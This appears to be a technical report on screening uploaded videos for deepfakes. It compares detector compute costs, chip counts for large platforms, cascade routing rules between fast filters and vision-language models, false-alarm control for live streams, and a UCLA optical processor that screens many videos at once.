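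Each of these figures needs a margin of error, which is wide when the test is small. If a filter misses none of n fakes, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kashani and colleagues used 105 different fakes in their test. Even if a filter caught all 105, its true miss rate could still be nearly 3%, or almost 300 of the 10,000 fakes in the example instead of 14. To show a miss rate of no more than 0.14%, a filter would have to catch every fake in a test of about 2,100 different ones.

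## What does one check cost, and how many can be run?

Kashani and colleagues argue that digital detectors scale badly because they need so much computing and energy, and this is their main reason for building a filter out of optics. Published running times support this argument for large vision-language models, but not for an ordinary neural detector, which can score a short video in a few hundredths of a second on one graphics chip (GPU).

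### The steps of a check

A video file stores only an occasional frame as a complete picture, and only the changes for the frames in between. A check therefore starts by decoding the file to rebuild the full frames. The system then picks some frames, finds and crops the face in each, runs a network on the crops and combines the results into one score.

The detector in *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 32 evenly spaced frames from a video. A smaller network finds the face in each frame, and the software straightens the face, crops it with some margin and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The main network then gives the probability that each crop is fake, and the video's score is the average of these probabilities.

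Detectors for AI-generated video can skip the face step because the whole picture is synthetic. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, STALL, which runs a general-purpose image network on whole frames. It then measures how closely each frame, and each change from one frame to the next, resembles real video.

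The computation in one check can be measured in arithmetic operations per video, a count that doesn't depend on the chip. TwinD's network has about 320 million parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and divides each crop into 256 patches. Networks of this type perform about two operations per parameter for each patch. For TwinD, that is roughly 165 billion operations per crop and 5 trillion per 32-frame video. Finding the faces probably adds about a tenth.

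Yermakov and colleagues report processing about 1,000 frames a second on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, or a 32-frame video in 0.03 seconds. This figure covers only the main network. The speed is about half the chip's theoretical maximum, which means the program is very well tuned, and many real systems will be slower.

Operation counts also leave out the time a system spends fetching and preparing frames. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (Aribe, 2025) timed every stage of a detector on an NVIDIA T4, a low-power chip from 2018. The test used 80 frames from each ten-second clip.

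| Stage | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|
| Reading the stream and sampling frames | 0.28 |
| Aligning faces and recompressing them | 0.42 |
| Measuring noise and compression traces | 0.46 |
| Running two neural networks | 0.54 |
| Combining the results and classifying | 0.29 |
| Drawing heat maps for a moderator | 0.18 |
| Total | 2.17 |

The two networks take only a quarter of the time. A first-line filter only has to produce a score, so it could leave out the heat maps, but it would still have to read the video and prepare the frames.

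Software can make an even bigger difference. *Frame Selection Strategies for Video Deepfake Detection* (Serackis, Jankauskas and colleagues, 2026) timed GenD, an earlier detector from the team behind TwinD, on an H100, a newer and faster chip than the A100. With 32 frames per video, 300 videos took 24.6 minutes, or 4.9 seconds each. That is about 150 times TwinD's network time, although the two networks are probably about the same size. With 16 frames per video, the run took 12.9 minutes, so nearly all of the time grows with the number of frames, at about 0.15 seconds per frame. The code is probably slow because it loads, prepares or scores frames one at a time.

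### Throughput and latency

*Spatiality-Frequency Domain Video Forgery Detection System* (2026) defines latency as the average time a model takes to process one video and give a prediction, and measures throughput in frames per second. Throughput determines how many chips an operator has to buy, and latency determines how long an upload or a person on a call has to wait.

A system can have high throughput without low latency. Yermakov and colleagues measured their 1,000 frames a second with batches of 128 frames, or four videos' worth. Large batches keep the chip busy, but the first video waits for the batch to fill. On a platform that receives a hundred videos a second, that wait is a fraction of a second. A newsroom that checks one clip an hour would run batches mostly empty, so its throughput would be much lower but still enough for its needs.

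Aribe's stages show the same difference. If each stage ran on its own hardware and worked on a different clip, the system would finish a clip every 0.54 seconds, the time the slowest stage takes. Each clip would still take 2.17 seconds to process.

### How many frames are enough?

Serackis and colleagues tested how much accuracy a detector loses when it is given fewer frames. They ran four existing detectors, without retraining them, on 300 videos from three standard face collections. Half of the videos were fake. They compared 12 ways of choosing frames, including even spacing, random choice, and selecting the sharpest faces or the most varied expressions. The AUC column shows the average across all four detectors and all 12 methods. The last column shows how long the study's frame-selection stage took on the H100 with evenly spaced frames.

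| Frames per video | Mean AUC | Selection time per video |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.5 s |
| 8 | 0.919 | 1.0 s |
| 16 | 0.922 | 1.9 s |
| 32 | 0.926 | 3.7 s |

Using 8 frames instead of 32 cuts the time by about three-quarters and lowers the AUC by only 0.007. The choice of detector matters more than the number of frames. GenD scored 0.931 with two frames, while SBI, an older detector, scored 0.902 with 32.

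Clever frame selection improved accuracy only slightly and could be very slow. The best method averaged 0.920, compared with 0.911 for even spacing and 0.914 for random choice. With SBI at 32 frames, a method that looked for varied faces and strong motion took 119 minutes for the 300 videos and had a lower AUC than even spacing, which took 19 minutes. Random choice took 88 minutes. Picking random numbers takes almost no time, so most of that must have gone into preparing frames to choose from, which better software could probably speed up.

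These results suit a first-line filter, but they have two weaknesses. The losses are measured in AUC, and sensitivity at a low false-positive rate could fall faster than AUC as frames are removed. Most fakes in these collections are altered from start to finish, so almost any frame contains evidence. An otherwise real clip with three seconds of altered speech would be much easier to miss if the filter checked only eight frames.

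### Larger models

Ordinary detectors already vary a lot in speed. Yermakov and colleagues found that the released code for DFD-HR, a competing detector, ran 15 times slower than TwinD. They left DFD-HR out of their tests on degraded video because running it on every version would have taken too much computation.

The company BitMind uses bigger networks than TwinD. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes one with about 1.12 billion parameters for general video and another with about 1.45 billion for faces. They have three to five times as many parameters as TwinD but normally use about 16 frames, so a check probably needs a few times as many operations. With efficient software, it would still take a small fraction of a second on an A100.

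Vision-language models need much more computation because they generate their answer piece by piece, and each piece requires another pass through the network. *Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed several ways of using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A direct answer took 1.5 to 1.6 seconds per video, and step-by-step reasoning took 2.1 to 2.9 seconds.

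Their own system uses five copies of a model. Four of them separately describe the texture, lighting, motion and physics of the scene, and the fifth reads the four reports and decides. This took 4.8 to 6.1 seconds. A single model that went through the same subjects in five turns took 7.1 or 14.2 seconds, depending on the model, because each turn could start only after the previous one finished.

The length of a model's answer may affect the time per check as much as the model's size does. Zou and colleagues got a direct answer about a whole video from InternVL3.5-8B in 1.6 seconds, with an output of about 85 tokens (words or parts of words). In *Look Before You Judge* (2026), the same model took 13.5 seconds for a single image on one GPU, and 20 seconds when it also inspected suspicious regions. At the speed Zou and colleagues measured, it could write more than 700 tokens in 13.5 seconds.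 Different hardware and software could also explain part of the difference.

The extra computing doesn't always produce a better check. On fakes from 20 generators absent from the training data, the five-model system caught 82%, while the most sensitive of five small detectors caught 43%. But the published scores imply that the five-model system also wrongly flagged about 42% of the real videos. On fakes from generators in the training data, all five small detectors were more accurate than the five-model system.

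### Smaller models

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation that detectors need. Binary neural networks, which date from around 2016, take this to an extreme by limiting each weight to +1 or −1. Each weight then takes up one bit instead of 16 or 32, and the chip can replace most multiplications with simple comparisons of bits. Researchers later built deepfake detectors this way. Such coarse rounding tends to reduce accuracy. Most GPUs are also designed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the savings are easier to get on special hardware.

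Later work has mostly used milder rounding, known as quantisation. *DeFakeQ* (2026) applies it to existing detectors and runs one on an Android phone at an average of 25 milliseconds per frame. At that speed, a phone could score 32 frames in 0.8 seconds, which would make it practical to check a video before an encrypted messaging app sends it. The paper reports a power draw of 87 milliwatts, which seems low for a phone processor under load, so the figure may not include all the power the check uses.

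Another approach is to vary the amount of computation from image to image. *Adaptive Gated Deepfake Detection for Low-Resolution and Resource-Constrained Environments* (2026) reports 0.14 milliseconds per image on one face collection and 0.25 on another, or about 7,000 and 4,000 images a second. Comparing these speeds with TwinD's 1,000 would be fair only on the same chip. A small model isn't necessarily fast. In the same tests, DefakeHop++, a detector designed to be lightweight, was quick to train but the slowest to run.

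### Ten million videos a day

A platform that receives ten million short videos a day gets about 116 a second. Checking 32 frames of each would mean processing about 3,700 frames a second. TwinD's network processes about 1,000 frames a second on one A100, so four A100s would be enough, or one if the filter checked only eight frames per video.

The table shows the same calculation for the other systems, multiplying 116 videos a second by the seconds each system takes per video. Except for TwinD, the calculation assumes that a chip handles one video at a time, so batching could reduce the larger numbers.

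| System | Hardware | Seconds per video | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinD, network only | A100 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Vision-language model, direct answer | RTX 5090 | 1.5–1.6 | 175–185 |
| Aribe's detector, all stages | T4 | 2.2 | 250 |
| Zou and colleagues' five-model system | RTX 5090 | 4.8–6.1 | 550–710 |
| GenD as Serackis and colleagues ran it | H100 | 4.9 | 570 |
| Vision-language model, five turns | RTX 5090 | 7.1–14.2 | 820–1,640 |

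GenD and the five-model system need about the same number of chips, but better software could probably make GenD many times faster. The five-model system has less room to improve because it has to write several reports for every video.

The figure of four chips leaves out decoding the videos and preparing the frames. If the videos last 30 seconds and have 30 frames a second, the platform receives about 104,000 frames a second. A decoder has to rebuild most of them to extract 32 evenly spaced frames from each video, even though the network scores only 3,700 frames a second. An operator can avoid much of this decoding by using only the frames that the file stores complete, by reading motion data straight from the compressed file, or by taking frames from the re-encoding that platforms already do. At the speed Aribe measured, sampling frames and aligning faces would alone occupy about 80 T4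 machines, although that test used 80 frames per clip. A video with four people also needs four crops per frame.

Long videos are a problem for accuracy as well as cost. In a two-hour film, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost four minutes apart, so a ten-second fake would have about a 4% chance of appearing in any of them. Even if one frame caught it, averaging would dilute that frame's score among those of 31 normal frames. BitMind's system can optionally cover the whole video with overlapping windows, which costs more. Scoring one frame per second of the film would mean scoring 7,200 frames, which would take an A100 about seven seconds.

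The calculation also assumes that videos arrive evenly through the day. If twice the average number arrive in the busiest hour, the platform needs eight chips instead of four, or it can let uploads queue for a while, though it can't do that with live streams. TwinD only scores faces, so a platform that also wants to catch invented scenes and cloned voices has to run other models on the same files.

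Even if all of this made a check take 50 times as much compute, the platform would need about 185 A100s. It would need roughly the same number of RTX 5090s to get one quick answer per video from a vision-language model.

### Is computing the bottleneck?

Computing power probably doesn't limit how many videos a large platform can check with an ordinary detector. Scoring the 1.4 billion videos that YouTube, Meta and TikTok receive each day would take about 520 A100s at the speed of TwinD's neural network. Decoding and preparing the videos could multiply that several times, but companies of this size buy far more AI chips than that. Live video would also need few chips. At one frame a second per stream, a single A100 could score about 1,000 streams at once.

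Kashani and colleagues' premise fits some other cases better. A small operator may not have a data centre, and a phone has to run the check on its own battery. Optical hardware might also use less energy per video, even where digital chips are fast enough. Running the five-model system on all 1.4 billion videos would take at least 77,000 RTX 5090s, so a platform that wants to use such models has to choose which videos to run them on.

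A cascade reduces the number of GPUs the large models need. If 1% of videos were fake, Kashani and colleagues' filter would flag about 520,000 of the ten million a day. The five-model system could examine those on about 30 RTX 5090s, instead of the 550 needed to examine all ten million.

Human reviewers are much harder to supply. Checking those 520,000 flags at one minute per video would take about 1,100 full-time reviewers. The second check from the million-video example would cut this to about 215, but Zou and colleagues' system is much less accurate on unfamiliar fakes than the check in that example, so the real number would be higher.

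## How does a system decide which videos get the slower check?

A platform that can't run a large model on every video needs a routing rule to choose which ones get it. The system can escalate every video the first stage flags, only those with uncertain scores, or those that would do the most damage if they were fake.

The rules differ most in how they handle the first stage's confident mistakes, which are fakes with very low scores and real videos with very high ones.

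| Routing rule | Fake with a very low score | Real video with a very high score |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything flagged | Passes unchecked | Gets a second check |
| Escalate only uncertain scores | Passes unchecked | Stays flagged, with no second check |
| Escalate by likely reach and harm | Gets a second check if it is likely to spread or do harm | Gets a second check if it is likely to spread or would do harm if fake |

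### Escalating everything flagged

This rule comes from face detection. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) set out to find faces in pictures quickly on an ordinary processor. A face can be anywhere in a picture and any size, so the program has to examine a huge number of small windows, almost none of which contain a face. They arranged classifiers from the simplest to the most complex. The program drops a window as soon as one classifier rejects it and sends the remaining windows to the next classifier.

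Because a rejection is final, they lowered the first classifier's threshold until it passed every face in their validation images, along with 40% of the windows without a face. This classifier needs only about 60 processor instructions per window. The full cascade has 38 stages and more than 6,000 features (simple comparisons of brightness). In a test with 75 million windows and 507 faces, it computed an average of only 10 features per window.

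Viola and Jones also noticed that the task is harder for later stages, because they receive only the windows that earlier stages failed to reject. At a given sensitivity, later stages therefore produce more false alarms than they would on ordinary windows. A deepfake cascade has the same problem when its second check wrongly flags the same real videos as the filter.

TikTok uses this rule to find videos that break its policies. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a first stage that compares each new upload with a bank of known high-risk videos and drops the 97.5% that don't resemble them closely enough. A vision-language model is then asked whether each remaining video breaks a policy, and the system computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the platform acted on 41% more videos on average,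 and precision improved by 19%.

These results don't measure how many violations the first stage misses, because all 50,000 videos in the accuracy test had already passed through it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this stage may miss some. A bank of known examples is especially likely to miss a new kind of fake. Staff can add an example quickly, but only after someone has found one.

### Escalating only uncertain scores

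In 1970, C. Chow showed that a classifier should decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below a certain level, provided someone else can always supply the right answer for a fixed penalty. In a cascade, the second stage supplies the answer, though it isn't always right.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COEF-VQ*, built such a cascade for ByteDance's short-video platform. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

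H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the first model gives class i, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, entropy is zero when the model gives one class 100% and highest when it gives each 50%. If the logarithm is in base 2, escalating every video with an entropy above 0.6 means escalating those that score between about 0.15 and 0.85.

They compared this rule with escalating the videos with the highest scores, using a test for unoriginal videos. Each rule could send 10% of the videos to a vision-language model. The table shows each rule's sensitivity when the threshold is set so that 70% of flags are correct.

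| System | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| First model alone | 84.5% |
| Escalating the highest scores | 83.1% |
| Escalating uncertain scores | 86.7% |
| Vision-language model on every video | 87.8% |

Escalating the highest-scoring videos did slightly worse than escalating none, probably because the first model was already right about most of them. This result may not apply to deepfakes. The highest-scoring 10% are mostly clear cases if unoriginal videos are common, but they will also include many of the doubtful ones if only 1% of videos are fake.

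In a separate test on inappropriate content, the cascade sent only 2.2% of videos to the large model. With the threshold set so that 70% of flags were correct, the cascade caught 65.2% of inappropriate videos, compared with 62.2% for the large model checking every video. With 80% of flags correct, the cascade caught only 43.9%, compared with 53.1% for the large model.

Dong and colleagues also ran a ten-day live test. Compared with the first model alone, the cascade cut the view rate of inappropriate videos by 9.9%. It needed at most 5% of the GPUs that the large model would need to check every video.

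### When is the first model's confidence enough?

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. It escalates an item x when

P(second model is right about x) − P(first model is right about x) > c

where c is the cost of running the second model, expressed on the same scale as errors. A rule based on the first model's confidence only estimates the second probability in this formula. That is enough if the second model is equally likely to be right about every item. It also worked well in their experiments when both models were good at the whole task.

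The confidence rule can fail when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model recognised many kinds of objects, while the second had trained mostly on dogs. When the first model was unsure about a picture of something else, the rule sent it to the dog specialist, which was worse at recognising such pictures. A deepfake cascade would have the same problem if it sent landscape clips it was unsure about to a detector trained on face swaps.

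Confidence is also a poor guide when the labels are unreliable, because both models' answers may then be guesses. Similarly, a video too blurred for any detector would take up a second check without getting a better answer. The third problem is a change in the data after training, such as the arrival of a new video generator.

Jitkrittum and colleagues had more success in these cases with a small extra network trained to predict when the second model would be right and the first wrong. In one test, however, the network fitted its training examples too closely and did badly on new ones. It also receives only the first model's output, so it can't distinguish a fake from an ordinary real video when that output is the same for both.

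### Escalating by reach and harm

The previous two rules ignore how much damage a wrong decision would do. Dong and colleagues suggest that view counts could also help choose which videos to escalate, but they don't test this. A simple version would multiply the probability that a video is fake by the further views it is likely to get and by the harm per view if it is fake.

Suppose one clip has a 5% chance of being fake and will get 200,000 views, while another has a 60% chance and will get 100 views. If each view of a fake does the same harm, the first clip matters more, because it has an expected 10,000 views of a fake, compared with 60 for the second. A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the second clip, because 60% is closer to 50%.

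Of the three rules, only this one can catch a fake that the first stage confidently passed. But the platform doesn't know how many views a new upload will get. It can estimate the number from the account's followers, or check the video again as views climb, but by then many people will have seen it. The calculation also needs calibrated scores, and when the first stage confidently passes a fake, its score is badly wrong. If it gives a fake video a one-in-a-million chance of being fake, even a million expected views may not be enough to get the video checked.

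Harm is harder to estimate than reach. A fake intimate video that circulates among a pupil's classmates gets few views, so ranking by views alone would put it near the bottom. The platform would need another signal, such as a nudity detector or a complaint from the person shown.

Reach is also useful for ordering the queue when the first stage flags more videos than the second can check. In the earlier million-video example, the second stage could check fewer than a quarter of the flagged videos. Checking those with the most expected views first might miss as many fakes as checking a random selection, but far fewer people would see the missed fakes.

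### A cascade that reads motion data

The cascade that Cakiroglu and colleagues published in July 2026 looks for AI-generated video and escalates uncertain clips. Its first stage uses information already in the video file. The codec (the software that compresses video) describes how one frame differs from another by dividing the picture into blocks and recording, for each block, where it found a similar one in the other frame. Each record is a motion vector, and together the vectors form the frame's motion field.

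The system processes a video in groups of 16 frames. It reduces each group's motion field to 13 numbers, four for the overall motion and nine for its frequency pattern, and combines them into a score. A higher score means the group looks more like generated video, where the motion field tends to be sparser. Scoring a group takes about 100,000 multiplications, compared with 18 billion for the usual second stage, a neural network that examines the picture itself in four frames.

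The system keeps the highest score so far, called the running maximum, and compares it with a threshold, τ. Just below the threshold is a band of uncertain scores, with a width of w. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score the next group of frames and update the running maximum.
2. If the running maximum has reached τ, flag the video as generated and stop.
3. Otherwise, return to step 1, unless the video has ended or the time limit has passed.
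4. If the running maximum is below τ − w at that point, pass the video as real.
5. If it is between τ − w and τ, run the second stage on the frames received so far and accept its verdict.

Suppose τ is 0.8 and w is 0.2. A video whose groups score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 has a maximum of 0.7, so it goes to the second stage. If a video's groups score 0.3 and then 0.85, the filter flags it after the second group. A video that never scores above 0.4 passes.

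Because the band is entirely below the threshold, the second stage checks only videos that the first would otherwise have passed. It can catch some of the fakes that the first stage missed, but any video the first stage flags stays flagged, even if the flag is a false alarm.

### What escalation costs and what it gains

Cakiroglu and colleagues give this formula for the expected amount of computing per video:

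E[C] = t̄C₁ + Pr(s ∈ W)C₂

- E[C] is the expected cost of checking one video.
- t̄ is the average number of groups that the first stage scores before it stops.
- C₁ is the cost of scoring one group.
- s is the running maximum when the first stage stops.
- W is the band of uncertain scores, from τ − w up to τ.
- Pr(s ∈ W) is the share of videos that end in the band and go to the second stage.
- C₂ is the cost of one second-stage check.

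C₁ is so small here that the total computation is almost exactly the escalation rate times C₂. An operator can therefore choose a computing budget and widen the band until the escalated videos use it up.

A second formula gives the cascade's error rate:

error = err₁ − (err₁ᵂ − err₂ᵂ)

Here err₁ is the share of all videos that the first stage would get wrong if it decided every case. err₁ᵂ is the share of all videos that are in the band and the first stage would get wrong, and err₂ᵂ is the same for the second stage. The cascade is more accurate than the first stage alone only if the second stage makes fewer errors within the band. Widening the band helps only if the second stage is also more accurate on the added videos.

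The main test used about 27,000 real and generated clips. A smaller test used 2,127 clips so that the researchers could also try a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which took 16 seconds per clip. The smaller test's results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and are not comparable with those of the main test.

| Test | Second stage | Share escalated | Result |
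|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (accuracy) | None | 0% | 0.75 |
| | Pixel network | 15% | 0.78 |
| | Pixel network | 89% | 0.69 |
| | Pixel network used alone | All clips | 0.76 |
| Smaller test (balanced accuracy) | None | 0% | 0.63 |
| | Pixel network | 24% | 0.65 |
| | Vision-language model | 24% | 0.72 |
| | Pixel network | 55% | 0.68 |
| | Vision-language model | 55% | 0.79 |
| | Vision-language model used alone | All clips | 0.80 |

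With 15% of clips escalated, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the pixel network alone and used a seventh of the computing. The second stage changed 190 verdicts, flagging 130 fakes that the first stage would have passed and wrongly flagging 60 real clips.

Escalating 89% of clips made the cascade less accurate than either detector alone. A band that wide includes many real clips that the first stage would have passed correctly, and the pixel network wrongly flags some of them.

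The vision-language model was a much better second stage than the pixel network, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on escalated clips against 0.61. But the cascade had to escalate more than half of the clips to come close to the accuracy of the vision-language model alone. If a platform with ten million videos a day escalated 24% of them, it would need about 440 GPUs to spend 16 seconds of GPU time on each escalated video.

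Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried a learned routing rule in place of the band. At 15% escalation, the learned rule scored 0.720 and the band 0.719. At 30%, the scores were 0.723 and 0.717. So the choice of second stage mattered far more than the method of picking uncertain clips.

### Why one threshold controls false alarms at any time

A system that checks a live stream repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a real video, the chance of at least one false alarm could be much higher by the end of the stream. Statisticians have the same problem when they check an experiment's results every day and stop as soon as the results look significant.

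The running maximum avoids this because it never goes down. If a video is flagged at any point, its final maximum will also be at or above the threshold. An operator can therefore run a sample of real videos to the end and choose the threshold τ so that no more than 5% of them reach it. For similar videos, the false-alarm rate will then be at most 5% wherever the system stops.

Using a separate threshold for each step, set so that exactly 5% of real videos are above it at that step, could flag more than 5% of real videos overall. The early thresholds would be lower because the maximum has had less time to rise, so a real video could cross one of them and still finish below the final threshold.

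Suppose the system checks 100 real videos twice. It flags five that score above a threshold of 0.6 at the first check, and five that score above a threshold of 0.8 at the second. If only two of the videos are in both groups, the second check adds three more, and the system has flagged eight real videos instead of five.

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate with both methods, aiming for 5%.

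| Test | One threshold | Threshold reset at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Longer clips, with real and generated ones matched in length | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| Pixel network in place of the motion stage | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| A second dataset | 6.8% | 19.1% |

Resetting was harmless in the main test but harmful in the other three. But a single threshold still exceeded the target false-alarm rate on the second dataset, because the real videos there differed from those used to set the threshold, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover that case. If a platform received ten million real videos a day, a rise from 3.9% to 6.8% would add 290,000 false flags a day.

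### How weak is the motion stage?

Over a full clip, the motion stage has an AUC of only 0.64. Some of that score may come from differences between the sources of the clips, because in a control test the same set-up scored 0.63 at telling one set of real clips from another, where a good deepfake detector should score 0.5. In the smaller test, the motion stage had a balanced accuracy of 0.63. If its false-alarm rate was close to the 5% target, it would have caught only about three in ten fakes.

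The AUC was 0.80 after the first group of frames and then fell. The generated clips in this dataset were shorter, so the real ones had more chances to produce a high score. When the clips had matching lengths, the AUC stayed at 0.68 throughout, so waiting for more video didn't help.

Much of the weakness comes from using the maximum. When Cakiroglu and colleagues averaged the same motion scores over the whole clip, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.885. An average can go down as well as up, so using one gives up the simple guarantee for live streams. But most uploads are complete before anyone watches them, so a platform doesn't need to stop early and could use the average.

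A large platform may not need the motion stage. In the same test, a detector called ReStraV reached an accuracy of 0.89 when it ran on every complete clip. It needs about 0.28 trillion operations per clip, far fewer than the roughly 5 trillion that TwinD performs in 0.03 seconds on an A100. The motion stage makes more sense for a live stream or a device without a GPU.

Even there, running time falls by less than the amount of arithmetic does. The researchers' program took 33 milliseconds to score a group on an ordinary processor, while the pixel network took 28 milliseconds on an A100 GPU. The program also spent about 0.4 seconds decoding the frames, because it used a standard video decoder to get the motion vectors instead of reading them directly from the compressed file.

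### CoCoDetect and SafeLens

*CoCoVideo* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a new dataset and a detector, CoCoDetect, which has a stronger first stage. A three-dimensional neural network processes 16 frames together, so it can detect patterns over time as well as within each frame. It scores each clip from 0 for fake to 1 for real, and any clip that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 goes to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters.

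The vision-language model receives frames from the clip, the first stage's score and instructions to look for physically impossible events, sudden changes and other signs of generation. The system then combines the two scores, giving the model's score more weight when its confidence is higher. In one example, the first stage gave a fake clip a score of 0.79, which meant probably real. The vision-language model detected that the generator had turned part of a suspension bridge into a chimney, and it classified the clip as fake with 95% confidence. The paper's formula gives a combined score of about 0.04, which means probably fake.

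Both models got another fake wrong. It showed a stream in a valley, with no obvious errors for the vision-language model to find.

The test covered clips from 13 commercial generators. The gate escalated about 2.5% of them, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.7% and AUC from 0.955 to 0.959. The accuracy figures are slightly inconsistent. The first stage correctly classified 89.8% of the clips it didn't escalate. Even if the vision-language model had correctly classified every escalated clip, overall accuracy would have been only 90.0%, a gain of about one percentage point.

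In the same figures, the first stage misclassified 11.1% of all clips. About nine in ten of these mistakes (10 of the 11.1 percentage points) were confident ones on clips it never escalated, so the second stage could not correct them. The first stage's scores were also overconfident. If they had been calibrated, it would have classified more than 90% of the clips it didn't escalate correctly.

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pattern to harmful video in general, including violence, sexual content and misinformation. A small classifier reads the internal state of a vision-language model, which takes about 0.04 seconds. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, the vision-language model writes out its reasoning before classifying the video, which takes about 5 seconds. The average time was 1.76 seconds, so the system must have escalated about a third of the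 videos.

Average accuracy across the seven categories rose from 73.1% to 76.7%, the same as when the slow stage checked every video. But accuracy on safe videos fell from 87.6% to 79.5%. This drop has little effect on the average because safe videos are only one of the seven equally weighted categories. On a platform where nearly all videos are safe, the slow stage would add far more false alarms than correct flags.

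### Routing when fakes are rare

The test of Cakiroglu and colleagues' cascade has a similar problem, because fakes are much more common in it than on a real platform. The first stage would pass every clip in its uncertain band, so its only errors there are missed fakes. If a share q of the clips in the band are fake, a second stage with sensitivity a and false-positive rate f improves accuracy only when

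q × a > (1 − q) × f

The vision-language model had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on escalated clips. If it caught 80% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 20% of the real clips, at least a fifth of the band would have to be fake for accuracy to improve. At those rates, if only 2% of the band were fake, the model would wrongly flag about 12 real clips for every fake it caught. An operator might still accept this if another check followed, but the accuracy gains seen in the test would disappear.

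The first stage's false alarms are a bigger problem, because the second stage never checks them. If 1% of videos are fake and the first stage's false-alarm rate is 3.9%, only about 21% of flagged videos would be fake, even if the cascade caught every fake.

If the system also escalated the flagged videos, the second stage could clear many of these false alarms, and the escalation rate would rise by only about 4 or 5 percentage points. The system would then escalate every video that scored above the bottom of the uncertain band, which is the rule Viola and Jones used, but with a lower threshold. This suits a first-line filter better than escalating only uncertain scores, unless the second stage lacks the capacity to check the confident flags too.

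Fakes that score below the band would still pass. To find them, an operator has to send some videos to the slower check regardless of score, chosen by how widely they are spreading or at random.

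## Can an optical processor screen many videos at once?

An optical processor that Kashani and colleagues built at UCLA can screen 15 videos at once. The videos share one beam of laser light, and the processor classifies each one separately by the brightness of the light at 30 places. The system, described in a preprint in May 2026 and later in the journal *eLight*, works about as well on a laboratory bench as in simulation. But an ordinary neural network does most of the processing before the light is involved, so the optics cut total energy use by only about 16%.

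### From video file to verdict

Light is a wave, and its phase is the point it has reached in its cycle. Delaying one part of a beam slightly makes that part reinforce its neighbours in some places and cancel them in others as the beam spreads, producing a pattern of bright and dark areas. A spatial light modulator is a small liquid-crystal display that sets these delays pixel by pixel. The one at UCLA has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and is about 15 millimetres wide.

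The system checks a batch of videos in five steps:

1. The software picks 12 frames at random from each video and crops the face in each one.
2. A small neural network, the encoder, processes each crop in two branches. One examines the picture itself and the other its frequency pattern (how much coarse and fine detail it has). The encoder combines the results and turns them into a small pattern of phase delays.
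3. The software lays out the 12 patterns from each of the 15 videos on the modulator, 180 patterns in all.
4. A green laser illuminates the modulator, which delays each part of the beam as the patterns specify.
5. The light travels on to a camera, where each video has two regions of its own. If the "fake" region is brighter on average than the "real" one, the system flags the video.

Each video needs two regions because brightness can't be negative. Subtracting one region's brightness from the other's gives a score that can be positive or negative, with zero as the threshold. The researchers also chose the distances and the positions of the regions to limit what they call cross-talk, which is stray light from one video reaching its neighbours' regions.

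To train the system, the researchers simulated the path of the light on a computer and adjusted the encoder until its patterns sent more light to the correct region. In the basic design, only the encoder is trained, because the light passes through just ordinary lenses and empty space after it leaves the modulator. The light combines the patterns from 12 frames into one score.

The encoder also processes each frame separately, and the frames come from random points in the video. This makes the system poorly suited to detecting unnatural movement from one frame to the next, which some other detectors rely on.

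### Layers that need no power

A more elaborate design puts one or two diffractive layers in the light's path. Each layer delays the light by a fixed amount that varies from point to point. Training sets these delays, and a manufacturer could then make the layers with the lithography tools used for other optical parts. The layers draw no power, and light passes through them almost instantly.

These layers are the trainable part of the optics, and they come from earlier work by the same group. According to UCLA, a 2018 optical network built by a team led by Aydogan Ozcan, the senior researcher on the deepfake project, could identify objects using no energy except the incoming light. That network's input was already light, but an uploaded video is a digital file, so the deepfake system has to use energy to decode it, encode it and display the result before the optics can process it.

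Fixed layers could also be awkward to update. When a new video generator appears, an operator can retrain an encoder in software, but changing a layer means making a new one. Retraining the encoder around the old layers may be enough, but Kashani and colleagues report retraining for new fakes only in the design without layers.

### Results on the optical bench

The researchers trained the system on Celeb-DF, a standard collection of celebrity face swaps. They tested it first on Celeb-DF clips left out of training, then on clips from Google's Veo 3. The table gives the preprint's results for the design without layers.

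| Test | Videos at once | Simulated accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 15 | 98.12% | 97.79% | 99.86% | 95.72% |
| Celeb-DF | 18 | 96.46% | 96.13% | about 100% | about 92% |
| Veo 3 | 15 | 95.32% | 94.80% | 97.61% | 92.00% |

With 18 videos at once, the measured accuracy on Veo 3 clips was 95.16%.

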